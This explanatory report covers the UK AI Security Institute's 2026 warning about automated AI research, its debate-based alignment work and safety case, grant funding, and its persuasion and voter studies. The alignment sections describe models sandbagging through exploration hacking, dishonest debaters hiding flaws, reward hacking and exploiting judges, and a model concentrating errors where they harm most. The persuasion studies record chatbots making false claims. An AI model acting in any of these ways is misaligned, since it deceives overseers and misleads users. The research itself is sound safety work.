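Both July incidents happened during testing, before any customer was involved, so testing a finished model shortly before release can't prevent harm of this kind. On 12 October, the Institute published its post on technical best practice, which set out the problems facing frontier developers and the practices staff thought most urgent. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026), published in the trade publication AI News, describes the post as guidance on gaps that appear while companies are training and evaluating their models.

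The post marks a change in the Institute's work on loss of control, which had mostly been about what models could do or were inclined to do. In the post, staff described how a developer ought to work. That is close to what a regulator would cover, though the Institute does not have a regulator's powers.

### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, de Zoete and Burnikell sent Burnham a four-page letter about AI companies' use of AI to build their next models. Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee the next day, and the government published it that afternoon.

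The Institute explained the terms the same day in its *Technical primer*. "AI R&D automation" means handing research work to AI systems, which already write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. "Recursive self-improvement" is the extreme case, in which AI systems develop their successors with no human intervention. In 2024, the Institute had paid the research group Epoch AI to interview AI researchers about the subject. The researchers disagreed about how far automation would go.

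In the letter, the directors wrote that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, which carried a Reuters report. The business site Inc. Russia gives these figures in its account of the letter:

| Measure | Early 2026 | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
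| Anthropic research tasks in which Claude did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
| AI agents' work managed each day by an average OpenAI researcher | About half an eight-hour day | Almost six eight-hour days |

By September, OpenAI's agents at customer prices would have cost about twice what the company paid its researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic had not yet recorded a new model being developed entirely without people.

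These figures show how much work the companies delegate, but not how much faster research is going. Suppose the tasks Claude led had taken up 26% of Anthropic's research time and now took none. Research would then run 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, AI would have to take over 90% of the work in the same way. The calculation leaves out extra projects that are only practical with agents, which could raise the figure, and shortages of computing power, which could lower it.

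The directors' main concern applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to check the work. Mistakes that those systems miss could affect the next generation of models. Companies also increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. Governments and independent researchers would learn late what the best models can do.

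The directors added that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems. According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary of press coverage, they also wrote that no known method could fully ensure that models act as their developers intend.

### How sure the Institute was

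In the letter's most quoted sentence, which begins "we believe, though remain highly uncertain", the directors warned that, on the current course, AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Associated Press, carried by WSOC-TV, reported only that the Institute was "not certain", which is weaker than "highly uncertain". Burnham also went further than the directors' wording when he spoke of a dangerous tipping point.

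According to Inc. Russia, the directors thought AI-assisted research could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027, but did not know when or by how much. They said this might not happen because companies could run short of computing power or new training data, and models may remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the companies' own assessments.

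Other researchers had made much the same point before the letter. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the research organisation RAND in October 2026, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that AI was already automating significant parts of AI research. But they knew of no disclosed system that set its own research agenda or designed its successors. They also thought it unclear how much AI was speeding up research, because companies do not systematically report how much of the work they have automated or how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas.

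*When AI Builds AI* (2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where experts disagreed about how far the automation of AI research would go. Much of the disagreement came from their different assumptions.

RAND's researchers are sceptical about the evidence for rapid acceleration but still see a need for oversight. They wrote that research agents already have an insider's access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, so anyone who compromised an agent could quietly influence later systems. That risk exists even if AI never designs a successor by itself.

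Paul Christiano, who sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and later worked on AI safety for the American government, thinks the danger is greater than the Institute suggested. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thought the Hugging Face break-in had followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, and that developers should probably slow down now. His estimate is a personal judgement, and he has long been more worried than most of the field.

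### What followed

In response to the letter, Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety for the G20 summit in Britain in November 2027. Through the compact, he wants independent checks on developers, open reporting of risks and incidents by developers, ways for people to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and the technology kept out of the wrong hands. He also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries. Downing Street added that the Budget had provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services, but did not give the Institute's share.

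The Institute must publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, the directors promised draft voluntary standards within weeks, covering the monitoring of frontier models, openness about automated research and risk management.

Some companies were already moving in this direction. On the day of the hearing, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, WSOC-TV reported. The blogger thezvi noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI had agreed to some form of embedded evaluators, outside testers who work inside the company. Such testers could see unreleased models that the company uses internally, the area where the Institute's directors thought governments were most likely to be left behind.

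The American government is the main obstacle to an international agreement. Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and the companies with the strongest models are American. The Institute's standards may therefore have more effect on developers directly than through any such agreement, at least until Trump's position changes.

Critics in Britain doubted that voluntary measures would be enough. Stuart Harvey, head of the data company Datactics, told ITPro that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country, because developers were unlikely to be open by choice. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had made a more urgent demand in September, in reply to a joint statement by heads of state. *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (Brakel, 2026) called for immediate pressure on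 the companies, more than a year before the summit at which Burnham hopes to sign his compact.

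## Alignment research and its funding

By the time the directors warned Burnham about the limits of current safety techniques, the Institute had been working on the problem for two years. It began with safety cases in August 2024, had an alignment team by March 2025 and opened a fund for outside researchers in July 2025.

Alignment was an unusual subject for a body founded to test models, and the Institute's interest in it owes a lot to Irving. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano (later an adviser to the Taskforce) and Dario Amodei (now Anthropic's chief executive) proposed a training method called AI safety via debate, which became the main example in the Institute's alignment research.

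### A safety case with four gaps

A safety case starts with a top claim, for example that a system is safe to use for a certain job, and splits it into smaller claims that would together prove it. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence. The Institute often writes sketches of safety cases, in which some of the evidence does not exist yet. Researchers can't use a sketch to show that a model is safe, but they can use it to see what evidence they still need.

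In May 2025 the AI Security Institute's alignment team sketched a safety case for a model trained by debate, in which two AI systems argue over an answer, a person decides which one won, and the winner gets the reward. The case's main claim is that this training has produced a system people can trust. To defend that claim, a developer would have to show four things.

| What the developer must show | What was missing in May 2025 |
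|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to debate well | A way to tell whether a model is holding back during training |
| The debate rewards correct answers if both sides play well | Rules that cope with obfuscated arguments and with judges' systematic mistakes |
| The system behaves much the same once people use it | A way to keep it honest when real questions differ from those in training |
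| Being right most of the time is safe enough | A reason to think the remaining mistakes won't fall where they do most damage |

The argument fails if any of the four claims is false. A developer who was 90% sure of each claim and could treat them as independent would be only about 66% sure of the top claim (0.9⁴).

Training rewards only what a model tries, so a model could deliberately avoid learning something by never trying it, which researchers call exploration hacking. The team suggested testing for this by freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the frozen debater still scores about as well, it was probably not holding back.

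Judges can make predictable errors, either on particular topics or because a debater has found how to manipulate them. In the discussion under its post, the team proposed assuming that judges get a small, unknown share of questions wrong. The outcome of the debate would then be "uncertain" whenever that many errors could reverse the answer.

Once the system is in use, developers could keep training it on the new questions people ask. This helps only on average, so one dishonest answer could still do serious harm. The team's simplest suggestion was to combine many answers so that nobody relies on a single one.

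### Honesty and asymptotic guarantees

The team started with honesty because a dishonest system could hide the information people need to keep it safe. People could ask an honest system whether a planned action would cause harm, and could use it for further alignment research without fear of sabotage. The team also thought honesty was easier to define and check than other parts of alignment. But debate rewards correct answers, which is not quite the same as rewarding honesty, because an honest system can still be wrong. The team listed a formal definition of honesty among its unsolved problems.

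The team also chose a standard of proof, the asymptotic guarantee, which falls between experiments and complete formal proof. Experiments on current models may reveal little about much stronger ones, and a complete formal proof that a particular model is safe may be out of reach. An asymptotic guarantee is a proof that if training has converged, meaning that it has settled on a stable result, the system has a certain property. In the usual form, for any error rate ε above zero, there is some amount of data, training time and network capacity beyond which the system answers correctly at least 1 − ε of the time.

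A proof of this kind does not show that training has converged, how much training that would take, or which answers will be wrong. If ε is 0.1% and the system answers a million questions, about 1,000 answers will be wrong. Most may do little harm if they are scattered at random, but a model with aims of its own could give wrong answers to the 1,000 questions that matter most and still satisfy the guarantee. The AI Security Institute therefore wants researchers who study the inside of models to look for the situations that would make a model behave badly.

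### Debate and obfuscated arguments

Debate is meant to let people supervise work they could not check themselves. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that writes a large change to a program. A second system claims that one function returns the wrong value. The two argue until they disagree only about which version of a software library the company uses. The human judge can look that up without reading the whole program.

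Debate works if the debater who is right can find the flaw in the other's argument. In 2020 the researcher Beth Barnes reported experiments in which dishonest debaters prevented this, though nobody had designed them to. They broke an easy question into sub-claims so hard that the honest debater could not tell which one was false, despite knowing that one was. This is called the obfuscated arguments problem.

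For example, suppose a dishonest debater multiplies two secret 500-digit primes and claims that the product is itself prime. In support, the debater lists thousands of sub-claims, each stating that no factor lies within a certain range. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so at least one sub-claim must be false. The debater needed only one multiplication to produce the number, but to find a false sub-claim the opponent would have to factor the number, which no known method could do in a reasonable time.

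The dishonest debater's work grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and the honest debater's grows exponentially. If the dishonest debater needed *n*² steps and the honest one 2ⁿ, a problem of size 100 would take the dishonest debater 10,000 steps and the honest one about 10³⁰, so training would reward lying.

Irving and two co-authors had already found one way to keep debaters from hiding flaws in 2024, by requiring them to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. But documenting every step made debate much less efficient.

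Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, keeps the short arguments but changes the two roles. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice must then claim that one of these probabilities is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If neither side can find the flaw, Alice can't show that Bob's probabilities are wrong and Bob wins, so a dishonest Alice gains nothing by hiding an error so well that even she can't find it.

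Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can always win this game if she can break her claim into solvable parts in a stable way. They also prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using not much more computing power than she does.

The stability condition excludes some correct arguments. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being right, and each is 99.9% likely to be. The conclusion is then about 90% likely. If Bob puts each step at 99%, it falls to about 37%, and Alice has to convince a human judge that he is wrong by less than one percentage point. The same change would barely affect an argument based on 100 tests, any 60 of which would be enough. Debate would reject the first argument even if it were correct. This makes the method less useful but not less safe, because Bob's guarantee holds without stability.

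### Results since May 2025

In the July 2026 version of their paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that the main theorem of an earlier preprint was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Three co-authors, from Berkeley and the University of Texas at Austin, found and corrected the error. The episode supports the Institute's view that theory needs outside specialists, but it also shows that a published proof can fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

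The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen have since improved on the protocol. In the 2025 version, the proof applies to a game in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob responds. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents rules under which honest and correct play is each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does. This result should depend less on the order in which the two systems learn.

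Other work measured how much a judge has to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, written partly at the Institute, use a method called cross-examination. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, Bob points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For a calculation with *s* steps, the judge needs to read at most

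log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, which are single yes-or-no pieces of information. That is about 23 bits for a million steps and 33 for a billion. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, though, so Bob can always find the error. It shows how little a judge might have to do once researchers have solved the problem of obfuscated arguments, but does not help to solve it.

The experimental results are more mixed. Early studies found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. Debate worked better than a single AI adviser when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not. By 2026 researchers were also using debate to train models, as *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes. In one study, training with a weaker AI judge raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

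Two further papers report benefits from debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that debate reduces reward hacking when an AI model, rather than a person, scores the answers in training. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task properly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate improves the rewards a weak judge gives.

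*Humans Correct Their Judgments* is less encouraging about AI judges. It found that people corrected their mistakes but weaker AI models did not. Each human participant judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence their judgement. Companies would prefer AI judges because human time is expensive, so needing human judges could make debate much more costly in practice.

The experiments mostly address whether debate improves judgements. The Institute had also wanted to know whether training reliably reaches the stable result that the theory assumes, whether instability is a real problem and whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking* identifies tasks with no automatic check as another gap, and these are the tasks people most need help supervising.

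### The Alignment Project

The Institute couldn't solve all these problems with its own staff and didn't plan to. Its alignment team thought that existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as then worked on alignment, and that many of these problems needed specialists in other fields.

The institute's first grants came from the Challenge Fund and a separate programme on societal risks. On 30 July 2025 the government launched the Alignment Project with more than £15 million and grants of up to £1 million, five times the Challenge Fund's limit. The White House had called for similar funding a week earlier, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

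The Institute asked for proposals on how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and on how to design systems that don't attempt such actions. *Our priority research areas* sets out both questions.

Control research addresses the first question. The Institute already had a control team, and the Alignment Project also funds outside research on the subject.

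The Institute also published lists of research problems by field, including learning theory and reinforcement learning. Its earlier list for debate divided the problems into experiments and theory. Experimenters could test whether small changes to an answer disrupt a debate, or build a collection of questions to see whether obfuscated arguments arise. Theorists could look for ways to make unstable arguments stable.

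Another problem on the list, unexploitable search, concerns tasks with many acceptable answers. A model asked to write a program could choose a version that works but contains a weakness the model could use later. The Institute wanted a method that makes the model choose among acceptable answers at random, so that it can't select one for its own purposes.

Applications were open for six weeks and drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The timetable in AISI's *How to apply* allowed only a week between the deadline and the first decisions. Staff judged each proposal on relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team's ability and how far others could act on the results. They shortlisted 101 and helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals.

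Irving wrote on Bluesky that about 100 proposals were very promising and that the fund was £13 million to £17 million short of what it needed to support them. In February 2026 new partners and £12 million of extra funding brought the total to £27 million, just under what he had asked for. That month the Institute announced 60 grants in eight countries. About one applicant in 13 succeeded, and the average grant was roughly £450,000.

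AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of them:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building "Scientist AI". One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying the economics of incentives to AI. They are studying, for example, how designers could influence a system's behaviour through what it remembers and forgets.
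- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

The grant to LawZero raises a question about conflicts of interest because Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board leads the project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Neither announcement explains whether board members helped choose the grants or how the project handled Bengio's position.

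The funders include companies whose models the Institute tests. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the launch, and OpenAI and Microsoft followed in February. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and said its money would not influence the choice of projects, according to Particle News' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. Other funders include the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, the British research agencies UKRI and ARIA, and several philanthropic groups.

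The Institute did not distribute all of its partners' money itself. Amii (2026), an AI research institute in Alberta, reported that two of its researchers were among four Canadians who would receive their grants through a Canadian programme. The total therefore partly reflects how well the Institute coordinated its partners' spending.

### After the first round

The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026 when it announced the grants. By mid-August, AISI's website for *The Alignment Project* said that AISI was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason.

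By then the fund had lost some of the people who had run it. Irving and two colleagues from the alignment team, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, had left to found Resolution, a non-profit first called Sequent, with researchers from the alignment group Timaeus. They planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Their departure may explain why the second round didn't open, though no published source links the two.

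Resolution soon had more money than the fund. Its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant of $108 million, with another $52 million if Resolution hires successfully and needs the computing power. Coefficient Giving is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the donor at the centre of the 2023 dispute over effective altruism. The full $160 million would be more than four times the £27 million for all 60 projects, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate of OpenAI's gift.

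Few results from the grants are public yet, which is normal for projects that began in 2026. *Mechanism design for alignment and control*, a September 2026 paper by Bergemann, Morris and Andrew Koh, is probably an early one, since it has nearly the same title as their project. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which cites it, came out of a collaboration with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The Australian government department that joined the coalition in February funded this work, but the paper may not have come from one of the 60 projects.

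### Doubts about theory, money and focus

Resolution accepts that the theorems describe idealised training, not the way companies train real neural networks. Its founders say asymptotic guarantees exist for some simpler learning methods but not for neural networks, where they do not intend to prove any. They plan to prove guarantees under stated assumptions, then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. A proof would then be one reason for confidence among others, and nobody yet knows how quickly that confidence should fall as real training departs from the assumptions.

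The Institute answered that theory should be only part of a safety case, alongside tests of models' behaviour and studies of their inner workings. The history of debate as an alignment method supports this, since Barnes found the obfuscated arguments problem through experiments and theorists then proposed a remedy.

Some of the research would be useful even if debate failed. One reader of the Institute's 2025 post did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the sub-problems in debate mattered for other methods too. Irving discussed the alternative with the interviewer Tom Reed in 2026, saying that the leading companies' plans could work but that nobody had a strong argument that they would.

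Funding is a harder problem. In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn asked whether spending on safety could keep pace with the industry's growth. The average grant would pay one senior researcher for about three years at the Institute's top advertised salary of £145,000. The fund could not match the companies' spending on large experiments.

But it could pay for theoretical work, which Resolution's founders think the companies neglect. Mathematicians and economists also need far less computing power than people who train models, so a modest grant pays for more of their work. The shortage of people may matter more. Resolution admits that the field has too few experienced researchers to lead new groups, and that its own recruitment may make this worse. Grants to people in other fields could eventually help, but only if some of the recipients stay in alignment research.

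The third worry is that funding external research takes attention away from testing. Alignment staff read more than 800 applications and now advise the grant winners, but other teams do most of the testing. Partners supplied much of the money, though the Institute hasn't published how much it contributed itself. Testing does not seem to have suffered, since the Institute published more test results for named models in 2026 than in any earlier year.

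By late 2026 alignment research looked more vulnerable than testing. In October the government promised the Institute another £120 million, and *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, in The Straits Times, described the Institute as a body that tests models before release. That month the Institute's *Current openings at AI Security Institute* listed one job in the alignment team, to lead work on the risks of AI agents and ways to reduce them.

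## Human influence and societal resilience

The Institute's research on how AI affects people and society goes back to its founding paper of 2023, and its alignment work began later. Critics who say the government cut the Institute's remit most often name this theme of people and society. On the day Kyle announced the new name, the Center for AI Policy warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing of focus". Since then the Institute has published persuasion experiments on tens of thousands of people, a study of voters and a survey of the tools that AI agents use.

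### One theme becomes two

*Third progress report* (Hogarth, 2024) divided societal impacts into AI's effects on its users and the tasks they use it for. The May 2025 research agenda made these separate strands, called human influence and societal resilience respectively.

The AI Security Institute's research on human influence covers three dangers. The first is open persuasion, deception and manipulation. The second is the one-sided emotional bond users can form with a chatbot, which makes them easier to manipulate. The third is influence that people don't notice, such as an assistant steering users towards a sponsor's products or a political party's views.

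The Institute mostly measures these effects by having people interact with AI systems and recording the results. In one planned study, a player acting as detective chats with another player and tries to work out their gender. The second player may be told to lie, and an AI can play either role. The Institute wanted to learn how well AI can read people's intentions and deceive them, because it considers these skills critical to any loss of human control.

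Societal resilience starts from the spread of AI through the economy and public life. The Institute named six large-scale risks to follow:

- people relying too heavily on AI
- AI agents that interact and destabilise markets or communications
- harm to health or security from unreliable answers
- economic instability caused by changes in the labour market
- AI built into critical national infrastructure
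- the spread of AI-generated content on a mass scale

Several topics from the founding paper fit within these two strands. Manipulation and psychological effects belong to human influence. Misinformation is no longer a named topic, but it overlaps with the last risk on the list, and the Institute's later studies measure whether AI makes false claims and whether people believe them. Privacy comes up only briefly, in the detective game, which also tests whether an AI can extract personal information.

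Neither strand covers bias or discrimination. The closest work is the detective game, which is also meant to test whether AI deceives some groups of people more easily than others. That would show who is vulnerable to AI, but not whether AI treats some people worse.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The largest human influence study appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025 (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). The Institute carried it out with researchers from Oxford, the London School of Economics, Stanford and MIT. The study tested whether larger models, or models that tailor their arguments to the individual, would be extremely persuasive, as many people had feared.

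*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, a 2025 preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, describes three experiments with 76,977 British adults recruited online between December 2024 and May 2025. That total may count some people more than once because it adds the three experiments together. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale of 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models, and then rated it again. The models argued for a set position on one of 707 issues. The researchers measured the effect by comparing final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

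Conversations with GPT-4o were about 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably of the same size, differed by 3.5 points. OpenAI had changed the later version's post-training, which is the further training a model gets after learning from its main body of text.

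The team then tried to make models more persuasive. Fine-tuning some on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations made no clear difference. It worked better to have the chatbot draft at least 12 replies at each turn and have a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations, pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised the effect of a small, freely available Llama model from about 6 points to 9, as much as the older GPT-4o. A developer's safeguards can't prevent someone from doing this on their own computer.

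Tailoring arguments to the individual added only 0.4 points on average, even when the model had the person's initial views, age, politics and other details. Telling the model to offer facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to moral values were less effective than facts and evidence, and some did worse than the simple instruction. Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

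When the models made more factual claims, they also made more false ones. An AI model with web search checked 466,769 claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, 62% were accurate when it was instructed to argue with facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The instruction to use facts also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

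The models' false claims do not seem to explain their persuasiveness. When the team told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. AISI's *How do AI models persuade?*, published with the *Science* paper, suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts and fall back on weaker ones.

The trade-off can still be harmful. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would move opinion by about 16 points, and by 26 among people who had disagreed at the start. It would make 22 factual claims per conversation, of which about 30% would be false. That is six or seven false claims, compared with about one in the average conversation the team tested.

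These results come from paid participants who talked to the chatbot for nine minutes on average. Nobody knows how many voters would choose to debate housing policy with a chatbot for that long. AISI also wrote that there was little evidence of anyone using such systems to manipulate people on a large scale.

### Against debaters and canvassers

A chatbot that moves opinion by ten points is worrying only if people could not do as well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether people could in four experiments. They posted the preprint in June 2026 and later added a follow-up from that September.

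Participants chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them of a position on British policy. To help the human side, the researchers let debaters vote on which issues to argue, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
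|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

No individual in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the AI's average. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters study the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. After about eight hours of this, they used more facts but were not clearly more persuasive.

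The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37 and no longer did better than the coached debaters. Its advantage in these experiments therefore came mostly from volume, which makes it less likely that training will help people keep up.

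Making more claims seems to persuade people whether or not the claims are true. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

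Most of these effects faded. At a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on people's opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a measurable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. A single conversation in spring would barely matter in an autumn election, but one in the last week of a campaign could, and so could a chatbot that people consult every day.

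The experiments covered only written conversations between strangers. A friend or a family doctor might be far more persuasive than a debating champion, because people already trust them.

### Voters and misinformation

The Institute's founding remit mentioned misinformation, and AISI returned to the subject in September 2025 with *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* AISI examined how many people used chatbots to learn about politics and whether they ended up believing false things.

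For the first question, it surveyed 2,499 adults around the time of the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% said they had looked for information directly relevant to their vote, equivalent to 13% of all eligible voters. Later American figures suggest a slower shift. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), by ISD, a research group that studies disinformation, reports that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots daily, but only a small proportion of voters knowingly turn to them for political information. The surveys cover different countries and probably asked different questions, so they do not show which result is closer to British habits now.

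For the second question, AISI ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. Participants rated how strongly they believed true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines. They then researched two of the four subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost the same amount in both groups. This held even when the chatbot had instructions to be persuasive.

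*Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the post, had an author at Anthropic, Saffron Huang. The Collective Intelligence Project had seconded her to the Taskforce in 2023. A finding that chatbots do not mislead voters benefits the companies that make them, so it would be useful for researchers without ties to those companies to replicate it.

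The voter study found people better informed and the persuasion studies found persuasive models less accurate, but they measured different things. In the voter study's trials, participants asked their own questions and the researchers checked whether they believed particular facts. In the persuasion experiments, the AI chose what to say and the researchers measured agreement with a policy. A person can learn true things from a chatbot and still end up with a one-sided view if the chatbot picks only the facts that favour its case.

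AISI concluded that widespread fears about chatbots and elections might be "somewhat exaggerated", but warned that models were becoming more persuasive. It acknowledged that it had tested a handful of models in short sessions, in one country and around one election. The research did not test whether chatbots favoured one party, although AISI gave biased answers as one reason for doing it.

### Emotional use

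Emotional bonds have the least published evidence of the three dangers in the human influence strand. The Institute's early work was about what people wanted from AI. In a survey of more than a thousand participants, most British respondents agreed that AI should avoid expressing emotions and should disclose that it isn't human.

The Trends Report of December 2025 described a representative survey of just over 2,000 British adults. A third said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and 4% said they did so every day, which would be about two million people if that holds for the whole adult population. Emotional use is not the same as dependence, and someone who asks a chatbot for advice after an argument may be no worse off. A survey taken at one moment also can't show whether frequent users were lonely before they started or became so afterwards.

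In its agenda, the Institute had planned to measure what happens when people spend a long time with AI systems that seek a relationship, and whether AI advice on health, relationships or careers leaves people better or worse off. Its two 2026 blog posts on human influence are instead about how models behave. In one, the Institute reports that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. The other introduces RealityTest, which checks whether an AI admits to being an AI when a user asks, in text and speech and in five languages.

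### Watching how AI spreads

The societal resilience team can't reproduce the labour market in a laboratory, so it has to find data on how people already use AI. In July 2025 it explained in AISI's *Navigating the uncharted* that it would prioritise risks that current or near-future AI made possible, that could do serious harm, and that the team could realistically track and reduce.

Those tests produced four priorities: overreliance on AI for critical decisions such as running energy grids, emotional dependence on AI companions, fraud and other crime, and instability in the financial system. Emotional dependence and crime had not been on the agenda's list two months earlier, although the human influence and criminal misuse teams already covered them. Jobs and the spread of AI-generated content dropped to a second group of subjects that the team was "interested in monitoring", which also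 included AI in education, healthcare and justice.

| Risk in the May 2025 agenda | Standing in July 2025 | Main published work by late October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overreliance on AI | Priority, for critical decisions | None listed |
| Interacting agents | Priority, in finance | Study of agent tools |
| Harm from unreliable answers | Not named separately | None from this team |
| Labour market | To be monitored | Productivity pilot |
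| Critical infrastructure | Part of critical overreliance | None listed |
| Mass AI-generated content | To be monitored, as part of the "information ecosystem" | None from this team |

The last column is based on the titles and summaries on the Institute's blog, so it leaves out anything the team reported only to ministers. Work on critical infrastructure is especially likely to stay private, because publishing which power or water systems depend on AI would help attackers.

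The most substantial study so far is *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), which examines the software tools that let AI agents act, for example by sending an email. Many developers now package these tools using the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets agents from different companies use the same tools. Because developers often publish these packages, Stein could collect 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 without asking any company for access.

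Stein sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Some only read data, others help the agent analyse or reason, and "action" tools change something, such as by editing a file or moving money. To judge how serious a mistake could be, Stein matched each tool to an occupation in O\*NET, an American database of jobs, and used the database's score for how much the decisions in that job matter. Stein measured use by download counts, which were available for 42,498 of the tools.

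Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads. Action tools rose from 27% to 65% of use over the period, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. Most action tools supported work of medium importance, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly.

The share of new tool packages written with AI assistance also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, so the number of human programmers is now less of a limit on the supply of tools.

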